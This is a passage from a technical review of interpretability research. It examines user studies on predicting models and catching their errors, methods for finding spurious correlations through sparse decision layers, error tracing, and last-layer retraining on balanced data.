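The task was also easier than predicting a decision. The annotators compared three images for one class and did not have to choose a class for an image, as a classifier does. The images were also far apart in the model's ranking, at roughly places 1 to 5, 500 to 1,000, and 2,500 to 5,000. Predicting whether the model will label a dog a Rottweiler or a Doberman would require the features of both classes and a much finer judgement.

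The study tested only the adversarially trained network, whose visualizations are unusually clear, and not an ordinary ResNet-50 or a text classifier. Annotators always saw the weights, so we can't tell whether they used them or just matched colours and textures.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An engineer who can predict a model's output may not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied both skills in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, which is like a decision layer with one output and familiar inputs.

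The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the two models made practically the same predictions, so the main difference between the groups was how the model looked to them. The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $1,516,000, which is surely too high.

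People predicted the two-input model best when they could see its weights. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worse than people who saw no weights. When the weights were hidden, the two-input model was no easier to predict than the eight-input model.

Predicting the model better did not help people make better estimates. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model's weights followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights, even though following it would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The number of inputs made no significant difference there (p = 0.29), so the harm seems to come from showing the weights rather than from using few inputs.

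The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, and produced the same pattern. The evidence on the number of inputs is less clear than in the first experiment. The number of inputs had a statistically significant effect on estimates for the unusual apartments in the second and third experiments, but the tests show only that the groups differed, not which did better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered the effect weak and did not pursue it.

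They had two explanations for why showing the weights did harm. One was that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The other was that people anchored on the model's inflated price, which they had just predicted correctly and could still see on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. The fourth, with 800 people, tested distraction more directly. Participants did not have to predict the model's output, so that prediction could not anchor their own estimates, and some read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people less likely to correct the model when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who were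 warned. Distraction therefore seems to explain at least part of the effect.

Weights can still be useful to engineers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they used the weights to design the unusual apartments, since the weight of $350,000 per bathroom showed them where the model would fail. Such cases would have been harder to find without the weights. Seeing the weights can therefore help someone search for faults, even though it can hinder someone judging individual cases.

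A sparse decision layer seems more promising for the first kind of work. An engineer can read a class's features, guess what would fool the model, and test the guess on new images. The third experiment suggests that people reviewing single predictions may do better if they decide on an answer before seeing the model's. These are extrapolations, because the participants were laypeople working with one regression model, and deep features are much harder to understand than the number of bathrooms.

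### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

People also tend to accept an image classifier's mistakes when it comes with an explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested four methods, none of them an elastic-net layer:

- ProtoPNet, the closest relative of a sparse layer, compares an image with ten learned example parts for each bird species and computes a weighted sum of the similarities.
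- ProtoTree arranges such parts in a decision tree.
- BagNet scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores.
- GradCAM draws a heatmap of the regions that mattered to an ordinary network.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The photographs showed birds, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

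| Method | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. When the model was right, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, GradCAM's figure fell to 26.4%. (Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet on wrong predictions in this task.)

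Participants who saw BagNet or GradCAM explanations also had to identify the species the model had predicted. BagNet's result is especially relevant to sparse layers because each species' heatmap adds up to its entire score, and the model picks the species with the highest total. With BagNet, participants identified the predicted species only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Even an explanation that contains the whole score can be too hard to add up by eye, though a list of numerical contributions would probably be easier.

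Participants and models also disagreed about which parts looked alike. Their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 for ProtoTree, and showed no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either. The same problem could affect a sparse layer, because a person who knows a feature's weight but misjudges how strongly the feature responds to an image will get its contribution wrong.

These results may be unfair to the prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE uses finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently. It also objects that HIVE hides the activation values and groups the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming. Their results therefore apply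 to simplified explanations, though the full ones might have been no easier to use.

Participants valued the explanations even though they had difficulty using them. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. The loss of less than two points on ImageNet would be acceptable by that standard, but the fact that people are willing to give up accuracy for explanations doesn't show that the explanations help them.

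### How many features can people use?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of explanations in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained a scene classifier's predictions with weighted sums of named objects, such as "bed" or "sofa". These sums resemble the class scores of a sparse concept model. Of the 125 participants, one group saw ten example images for each class. The others ticked the objects they saw in a photograph, and a web page used the ticks to compute scores for four classes.

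| Explanation | Objects recognized (%) | Median seconds per image | Model's prediction identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | — | 11.6 | 60.0 |

For the three groups with concepts, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest based on people's ticks matched the model's prediction, not how often people guessed the prediction themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true object labels give the right class, so perfect ticking would have scored 100%. Errors in recognizing everyday objects lowered this to about 64%. People would presumably make more errors with deep features that have no names.

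Longer lists made people miss more objects but did not make their predictions noticeably worse, possibly because the extra concepts made up for the ones they missed. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless recommend a limit of 32 concepts, largely because of participants' stated preferences. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and saw how accurate each explanation was, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers note that developers debugging a model may be more willing to accept a long explanation if it is correct.

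These concept counts are not directly comparable with the number of features per class, because participants used 8 to 32 concepts in total to compare four classes. Four classes with 20 features each could involve up to 80 different features, and even four classes with five each could involve up to 20.

In the apartment experiments, eight inputs with visible weights were already too many, but here 32 concepts worked about as well as eight. One likely reason is that participants in the apartment experiments had to do the arithmetic themselves, while here the web page did it. If so, software that adds up the contributions may help an engineer more than cutting the list from 20 features to five. QPM also makes the arithmetic easier, by giving every feature the same weight. Neither set of experiments supports the fixed limit of five that Norrenbrock and colleagues use.

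### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies have mostly tested whether individual concepts make sense. *Show and Tell* (2025) presents a concept bottleneck model that also locates each concept in the image. In its study, 25 people looked at the five images that most strongly activated a neuron, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the neuron's label described it. The model's concept neurons scored significantly better than the output neurons of an ordinary ResNet-50.

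*FaCT* (2025) used a similar test for concepts from a DenseNet-121, and 38 people completed the survey. They saw the ten strongest images for each concept, sometimes with the relevant pixels highlighted. No participant saw the same concept both with and without highlighting, so recognizing it from an earlier question could not affect the comparison.

These tests can show that a feature has a clear name, which a readable decision layer needs, but not that people can combine several features to predict a class. A feature may also respond to something else outside the inputs that activate it most, as BERT's neuron 221 did.

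In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers judged whole explanations, saying whether they agreed that the concepts were visible features, described the image faithfully and had a clear causal relationship with the prediction. The volunteers saw only correct predictions, so the study could not show whether they would also have accepted explanations for wrong ones, as Kim and colleagues' participants often did. Agreement is also a weak measure of understanding. In *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding lower after learning how well they had done.

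The task in *Clarity* (2026) is closer to debugging. Participants saw up to 70 of a concept model's most active concepts, colored green if they supported the prediction and red if they opposed it, and judged from these alone whether the model was right. The researchers used the study to check their measure, which penalizes explanations that are too dense or inconsistent. Such a measure has to detect differences like the one in their example, where an L1 method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another method selected 54 for the same images, 11 of them correct.

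For layers with five features per class, *QPM* bases its claim of better interpretability on computed measures, such as how general the features are and how clearly they are on or off. These measures are easy to compute and repeat, but they may not predict how well people do. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between three automatic measures of heatmap quality and participants' confidence in the model's predictions.

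To test these layers directly, researchers could show people the features of two similar classes and ask which class the model will choose for a given image. Some of the images would be ones the model gets wrong. A computer would also predict the model's choice, using only the displayed features. The results would show how well people can use a short list of features and how much of the model's decision can be predicted from that list.

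## Finding spurious correlations through a sparse layer

An engineer can search a sparse layer for cues that a classifier should not depend on, such as the water around a snorkel. Wong and colleagues found several such cues in comment classifiers and ImageNet networks, and confirmed some of them by editing the inputs. But nobody knows how many spurious cues those networks contain, so the experiments cannot show how many this search misses.

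### Identity words in comment classifiers

Researchers already knew that Toxic-BERT treats mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. To measure this bias, Daniel Borkan and colleagues needed comments labeled with the identity groups they mention. Wong and colleagues looked for the same bias in word clouds, which show the 30 words that raise a feature's activation most. In the clouds for the sparse layer's toxicity features, 27% of the words referred to identity groups but were not toxic in themselves. For the dense layer, the share was 7.5%, even across the ten features with the largest weights.

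An engineer might dismiss two such words as noise, but probably not eight. Still, the researchers knew about the bias before they read the word clouds. The Toxic-BERT example therefore shows that a sparse layer can make a known fault easier to see, but not that it leads people to unknown ones.

Debiased-BERT is better evidence, because its designers had trained it to remove this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words no longer stood out among the signs of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count as evidence against toxicity. The training had apparently reversed the bias, so the model might classify an insult as harmless if the insult mentioned a religion.

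Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then labelled 74.4% of them as non-toxic.

This figure measures how often the label changed, not how much the word changed the score. In the paper's three examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and falls to between 0.45 and 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. The elastic net shrinks the weights, which may leave many comments so close to the threshold that a small change in score flips the label. The experiment also has no control word. Adding "geography" to the same comments would show how many flips come from mentioning a religion and how many from adding any word to the end of a sentence.

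### Checking the original classifier

Wong and colleagues also gave the edited comments to the original Debiased-BERT with its dense layer, because the sparse classifier is not the one in use. The original model labelled 62.2% of them as non-toxic. Without this check, an engineer could not have known whether the fault came from the original network or from refitting its final layer.

The 62.2% may overstate how often the added word changed the dense layer's prediction. The researchers chose comments that the sparse layer had labelled correctly, and the dense layer may have missed some of these before the edit. They don't report how many, but the accuracy figures set a limit if the comments came from the balanced test set. The dense layer is wrong on 8.39% of that set, and half of the set is toxic, so it misses at most 16.8% of the toxic comments. By the same reasoning, the sparse layer catches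 at least 75.2% of them. The dense layer therefore missed at most 22% of the chosen comments before the edit, and the added word changed its prediction on at least 40%. So the dense layer has the fault too, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

With images, the sparse classifier's faults carried over less reliably to the original dense classifier. Wong and colleagues took photographs from other classes, marked a region by hand, and blended in a pattern from an internet image search. Adding water made the sparse classifier predict "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence made it predict "ballplayer". They report, without giving numbers, that such edits consistently changed the sparse classifier's prediction but changed the dense one's only "in some cases".

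Edits like these also work without a sparse layer if the suspected cues come from another source. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of training texts, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur but have no logical bearing on the task. Each proposal includes a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A second language model later edits texts so that the researchers can test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. This tests the original classifier directly, but the patterns come from the texts rather than from the classifier's features, so the method never tests a cue that the first model fails to propose.

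Looking at what activates a dense classifier can sometimes reveal a simple cue just as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One dictionary entry separated the two well but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led them to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation.

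### What annotators saw in ImageNet features

Wong and colleagues had no word clouds for images, so they paid people on Mechanical Turk to name the patterns. This study used an ordinary ResNet-50, with its dense layer and with a sparse one:

1. For each layer, pick 1,000 random pairs of classes that share a feature. The feature's weight must be more than 5% of the maximum for both classes.
2. For each class in the pair, show the three images that activate the feature most strongly, along with the class name.
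3. Ask whether the six images share a prominent pattern and, if so, what it is.
4. Ask, separately for each class, whether the pattern is part of the object or of its surroundings.

Using two classes helps isolate the pattern that activates the feature. The last question is separate for each class because the same pattern can be part of the object in one class and part of the background in the other.

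Five people did each task. Wong and colleagues kept tasks with at least three answers and took a vote weighted by confidence, as in their simulation study. Annotators named a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They judged a smaller share of the named patterns to be spurious with the sparse layer. Their descriptions were mostly about colour and shape.

The smaller share could mean that the elastic net tends to drop spurious features, or it could come from how the researchers chose the pairs. With about 20 features per class, each of the 2,048 features serves about ten ImageNet classes on average, and classes that share a feature may well be similar, such as two dog breeds with the same ears. In a dense layer, a feature can have a substantial weight for far more classes, so a random pair is more likely to have little in common. People would find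 it easier to name a pattern shared by two dog breeds, and the pattern would more often be part of the animal. Both results could therefore appear even if the two classifiers depended equally on backgrounds. Showing annotators the same classes and features for both layers would remove this difference, but it would no longer test the features each layer prefers.

The sparse layer can reveal more spurious patterns than the dense layer even if annotators call a smaller share of its patterns spurious. Suppose they name a pattern in 40 of 100 tasks for the dense layer and call 40% of those patterns spurious, which makes 16. If they name one in 60 of 100 tasks for the sparse layer and call 30% spurious, that makes 18.

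To choose between these readings, we would need to know which cues the network uses. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that identifying them is difficult without group labels, which record both the class and the spurious attribute of each image, such as "waterbird" and "water background". ImageNet has no such labels. The annotators' answers can suggest cues to test, but we can't use them to work out what fraction of the network's spurious cues the annotators found. The study also left out features tied to only one class, because every task needed two classes.

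### Ranking the features of a dense layer

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, criticize this study because annotators saw whole images without being shown which region activated the feature, and even images from two different classes can share several patterns. They also write that the method of Wong and colleagues cannot analyse ordinary networks. That claim is too strong, since the annotation study used an ordinary network.

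Their own method does without a sparse layer. They take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and rank its features separately for each class:

importance = weight × average activation

The average covers the training images that the network assigns to the class. Unlike a ranking by weight alone, this ranking places a feature low if it has a large weight but is rarely active. People then examined the top five features for each of 232 classes, using heatmaps and amplified versions of the images to see where each feature responds. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and these were spread across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious.

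The spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, and Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough search may need more than five features per class. If spurious cues tend to matter less than the object itself, they are also the first to disappear when an engineer shortens a sparse layer's list of features.

To find out whether ordinary networks depend on the same cues, Singla and Feizi marked image regions for each feature, using its heatmaps for the 65 most strongly activating images in the class. New annotators judged that the heatmaps for the most and least activating of these images showed the same pattern for 152 of the 160 spurious features. Singla and Feizi then added visual noise to the marked regions and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. This works even though the two networks have different features, because the regions are defined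 by their location in the image.

For the class "drake", a male duck, the ordinary network was 95.4% accurate on the unaltered images. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Of the 93 classes, 34 had a spurious region where noise lowered accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some part of the object. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, because it can compare the most important spurious region with the least important part of the object. The drake result is more convincing because every spurious region mattered more than any part of the bird.

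### Combining features that vary together

Searching one neuron at a time may not work if a cue is spread over many neurons. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore combine features before people inspect them. For each training image of a class, they list how much each of the 2,048 features contributes to the class's score, then run principal component analysis on these lists. If only some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, the contributions of the features that respond to feeders will rise and fall together, and the analysis can collect them into one component.

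The components still account for the whole score:

s = α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈ + constant

Here each α is one component's contribution for the image. Their sum is as exact as the sum in a sparse layer, and it describes the original decision layer instead of a refitted one. But each component mixes all 2,048 features and belongs to only one class.

Neuhaus and colleagues also look for harmful spurious features, which they define as cues that are enough on their own to make the network predict the class. For each class, they take the 128 components that vary most and, for each component, alter a grey image to increase its value. They keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. A person then compares each image with the five training photographs that have the highest values for that component. For a bird class, for example, a component is suspect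 if its synthetic image shows mainly a feeder and no bird. One researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

They confirmed these findings with real photographs that show the cue without the object. Four different networks predicted the missing object when shown hummingbird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without a freight car and eucalyptus plants without a koala. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still predicted "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers searched for photographs on which all four networks failed, so the examples show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs.

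For a broader test, they collected 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 classes. The score is the probability that a network rates a genuine photograph of the class higher than a cue-only one, so a network that did not rely on the cue would score close to 1. The adversarially trained network in which they had found the cues scored 0.630. Its score is low partly because the photographs had to fool at least two of four networks, and it was one of the four. ViT-B and VOLO-D5, two ordinary networks not used in the selection, scored 0.850 and 0.882. They also rely on spurious cues, but less strongly, much as the dense Debiased-BERT did.

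Neuhaus and colleagues also compared their components with single neurons on the network Singla and Feizi had used. For "hummingbird", the five highest-ranked neurons all responded to similar photographs and none detected feeders, even though feeders are visible in about 15% of the training photographs. At least one of the top five components did detect them.

An elastic net might avoid some of this repetition because it tends to skip near-copies. None of these comparisons includes a sparse layer, so it is unknown whether an elastic net would have reached the feeder.

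### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can get around the lack of ground truth by planting a spurious cue themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. Their other two cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

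They then checked that the network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class with the cue. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they treated the network as faulty. For comparison, they used a non-faulty network whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The researchers tested heatmaps of important pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies; and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test a sparse layer. When they knew about the tag and showed the network an image that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it. But heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that isn't there. None of the methods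 handled the blur well.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. For these images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of the faulty and the sound network and concluded that the heatmaps gave no reliable warning. But on bone age, three of the four heatmap methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which their scale classes as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. Still, an engineer usually has no sound network for comparison, and a difference on images without the tag doesn't identify the tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

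Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
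|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they knew about possible cues and had TCAV. Among those who did not know about the cues, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the rating from 4 to 3, so these explanations may have raised some doubt.

A sparse layer could be better at revealing unknown cues, because the engineer doesn't have to choose the right image or name the right concept. If one of the listed features responds to the tag, the X-rays that activate it most will have tags, even if nobody suspected that tags were a cue. The engineer would still have to check whether the feature responds to the tag or to the young hand that always appears with it, for instance by hiding each in turn. A blurred background would probably still be hard to notice.

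A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of this kind, in which people had to discover a planted cue from a sparse decision layer. The closest experiments each lack a part of it:

- TravelingBirds, the bird dataset with artificial backgrounds, contains a planted cue that a glm-saga layer depended on, but nobody had to find it from the layer's features.
- *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) made every odd digit in the training data green. The ordinary concept bottleneck models kept a connection from colour to the odd-or-even answer, which someone could in principle have read from the model. The experiment measured how well the models recovered after corrections to their concepts, not whether people noticed the connection.
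- *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. An automatic procedure clearly named three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. The procedure works with any classifier and uses no sparse layer.

The method of Adebayo and colleagues would be easy to adapt. Researchers could plant a cue, fit one sparse layer to the faulty network and another to a sound one, and ask people who don't know about the cue to look for problems. They could then weaken the cue by adding it to fewer and fewer training images, and see when it disappears from the list while the dense layer still responds to it.

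### Cues that the penalty removes

Such a test matters because the elastic net can hide a fault in the original network. Its L1 penalty can set the weight of a weak spurious feature to zero, while the dense layer, trained without that penalty, still gives it a small weight.

The sparse layer may omit a spurious feature that the dense layer uses, such as one that responds to the hummingbird feeder. Once the layer has features for the bird itself, the feeder feature helps only with photographs in which the bird is small or partly hidden, and that may be too little for the sparse layer to give it a weight. If the dense layer gives it a weight of 0.3, a close-up of an empty feeder that produces an activation of 8 adds 2.4 to the dense layer's hummingbird score, which could be enough to decide the prediction. The engineer sees no feeder in the sparse layer's list and so has no reason to test for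 it.

The omission would not be visible in the accuracy figures. Most test photographs with a feeder also show a hummingbird, so a layer without the feeder feature classifies nearly all of them correctly.

A cue can also disappear from the sparse layer because it is spread across many features. Suppose fifty features each respond weakly to water and strongly to other things. A dense layer can combine them so that the responses to water add up and the other responses cancel out, but no single feature may be useful enough to get a nonzero weight in the sparse layer. The grouping effect of the L2 penalty helps little here, because these features are not close copies of one another.

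A dense layer can rely on many features beyond its most prominent ones. Debiased-BERT's dense layer labelled 91.61% of comments correctly for toxicity with all its features, and still labelled 83.26% correctly without the five features with the largest weights.

A clean list is therefore weak evidence that the dense classifier is sound, if that classifier stays in service. The engineer can look for weaker features further down the regularization path, although each step adds more features to inspect. It is also useful to search Neuhaus and colleagues' components, which come from the dense layer itself and can combine a cue spread across many features into one component. Neither method is needed for a known or suspected cue, since the engineer can give the original network an image of, for example, an empty feeder and see what it predicts.

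## Tracing individual errors and editing the layer

With a sparse layer, an engineer can trace a wrong prediction to the few features that caused it, often just one. Deleting that feature is not a reliable fix, because the layer may also use it to classify other images correctly, and other features may encode the same misleading cue. Refitting the layer on data where the cue is not correlated with the class can address both problems, but the engineer must first identify the cue and find such data.

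### Ranking features for a wrong prediction

Wong and colleagues rank the features behind an error by how much each one favoured the predicted class over the true class:

γ = (weight for predicted class − weight for true class) × activation

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a pier as a suspension bridge, and three features are active:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for bridge | Weight for pier | γ |
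|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cables | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Water | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Planks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

If both biases are zero, the bridge scores 2.5 and the pier 2.0. The three values of γ add up to this margin of 0.5. The cables contributed most to the error, and the planks did most to counteract it.

Setting a feature's activation to zero subtracts its γ from the margin. Without the cables, the margin is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so the pier class scores higher. Zeroing a single feature can reverse the order of the two classes only if its γ is larger than the margin, so if zeroing the top-ranked feature doesn't reverse them, zeroing any other single feature won't either. To correct the prediction, the true class must also score higher than all the remaining classes.

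### How often one feature is responsible

Wong and colleagues report in their main text that setting one feature to zero corrects over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet. Their appendix gives 26%, or 5,673 images, for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

These figures are hard to judge because the paper gives no comparison figures for the second-ranked feature or the dense layer. If many errors have a small margin, switching off any of several features might correct them, not just the top-ranked one. Switching off the top-ranked feature fails to correct about three quarters of the adversarially trained network's errors, so for those the engineer has to consider several features together.

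The researchers also tested whether people could see why the feature responsible for an error had responded. They drew 1,330 of the 5,673 images and showed each to five annotators, without the true or predicted class. Each image appeared beside visualizations of two features. One most favoured the true class. The other was either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, one picked at random from all 2,048. Annotators selected every pattern that matched the image, then chose the better match.

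| Second feature shown | Matches the image (%) | Better match than the true class's feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the error | 70.7 | 60.1 |
| Random | 16.6 | 10.6 |

In most cases, people could also see the pattern that misled the model, which makes the error easier to understand. For example, if the model mistakes another object for a maraca because it has red tips, the paper suggests that a designer could add photographs of maracas without red tips to the training data.

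The control made the task easy, however, because the responsible feature had to be active on the image to cause the error, while a random feature may have been almost inactive. The result therefore shows that people can recognize an active feature from its visualization, but not that they can pick out the harmful one among several active features. A fairer control would be an equally active feature that did not favour the wrong class. The test also used only errors that one feature could explain, on a network with unusually clear visualizations.

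### A diagnosis that needs the right answer

The ranking can diagnose errors but can't correct them when the classifier is in use, because the formula contains the weight for the true class, and the true class of a new photograph is unknown.

Using the runner-up instead would also overturn correct predictions. For example, suppose a photograph of a real suspension bridge has activations of 3.0 for cables, 1.5 for water and 0 for planks. The bridge scores 3.3 and the pier 1.2, a margin of 2.1. The cables have a γ of 2.4, which is more than the margin, so removing them would change the correct answer to "pier".

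Switching the feature off permanently has the same drawback, since it would correct the classification of the pier photograph but cause the bridge photograph to be misclassified. To find out whether a deletion is worthwhile, the engineer has to count both corrections and new errors on held-out images. Wong and colleagues count only the corrections, and the responsible feature can differ from image to image.

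### Changing a word or part of an image

An engineer can also leave the model alone and change the input. A counterfactual is an input altered just enough to change the prediction. For film reviews, Wong and colleagues generate counterfactuals automatically from the word clouds:

1. Find the features that treat a word in the sentence as evidence for the predicted label. Either the word raises the feature and the feature has a positive weight, or the word lowers the feature and the weight is negative.
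2. Pick one of these pairs of word and feature at random.
3. Replace the word with a random word from the same feature's opposite cloud.
4. Run the classifier on the new sentence.

In "something likable about the marquis", the method replaced "likable" with "irritating", and the score for a positive review fell from 0.73 to 0.34. Among sentences for which the method found a substitution for both layers, these substitutions changed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

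We would expect this gap because step 2 chooses a feature at random. A dense layer gives nearly all 768 features some weight, so the method will often pick one with little influence. A feature's presence in the sparse layer is a sign that it matters. Wong and colleagues conclude that a sparse layer makes it easier to identify features that cause the prediction. But a new word changes many features at once, so a changed label does not prove that the chosen feature was responsible. Replacing the same word with a negative word from an unrelated feature's cloud would test this.

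In the review example, a changed label is not evidence of a fault, because a review that calls the marquis irritating is less favourable. The sparse classifier did show a fault on the photographs with added water, where it predicted "snorkel" although nobody had added a snorkel.

### Classes that share features

Wong and colleagues also found that the model tended to confuse two classes more often when they shared more features in the sparse layer. They measured each pair's confusion rate in both directions and used the higher one. For "pier" and "suspension bridge", which share several features, the two rates were 16% and 24%.

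Sharing features between classes could cause errors directly, since a feature with the same weight for both classes cannot help separate them. But piers and suspension bridges also look alike, which would on its own lead to both confusion and shared features, so giving the two classes separate features might not help. The list of shared features is still useful for deciding which photographs to collect, such as piers with cables.

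### Refitting the layer on balanced data

Refitting the layer, unlike deleting a weight, lets the remaining weights adjust. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that refitting can greatly reduce a network's dependence on a known cue.

The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, all but 240. Researchers divide such data into groups, one for each combination of class and cue (here, the background), and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

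A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. The network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, but its decision layer gave too much weight to the background. They also found that the score for an image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that a new decision layer could reduce the background's contribution without losing the bird's.

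The method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze the feature extractor.
2. From held-out data, take all the images in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
3. Standardize the features and fit a new decision layer with an L1 penalty.
4. Repeat the fit with ten random selections and average the weights.

The next table gives the results on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph is blond; in MultiNLI, how two sentences are related; and in CivilComments, whether a comment is toxic.

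| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group, before (%) | Worst group, after (%) | Average, before (%) | Average, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Some drop in the averages is expected because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually predicts the correct class. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels for every training image.

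The L1 penalty matters because the balanced set is small. For Waterbirds, the set has about 500 images for 2,048 features, so a layer can easily overfit. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty is meant to improve accuracy here, not to produce a list of features for someone to read. Averaging the ten fits makes the layer less sparse, because a weight that is non-zero in any one of them will almost always be non-zero in the average.

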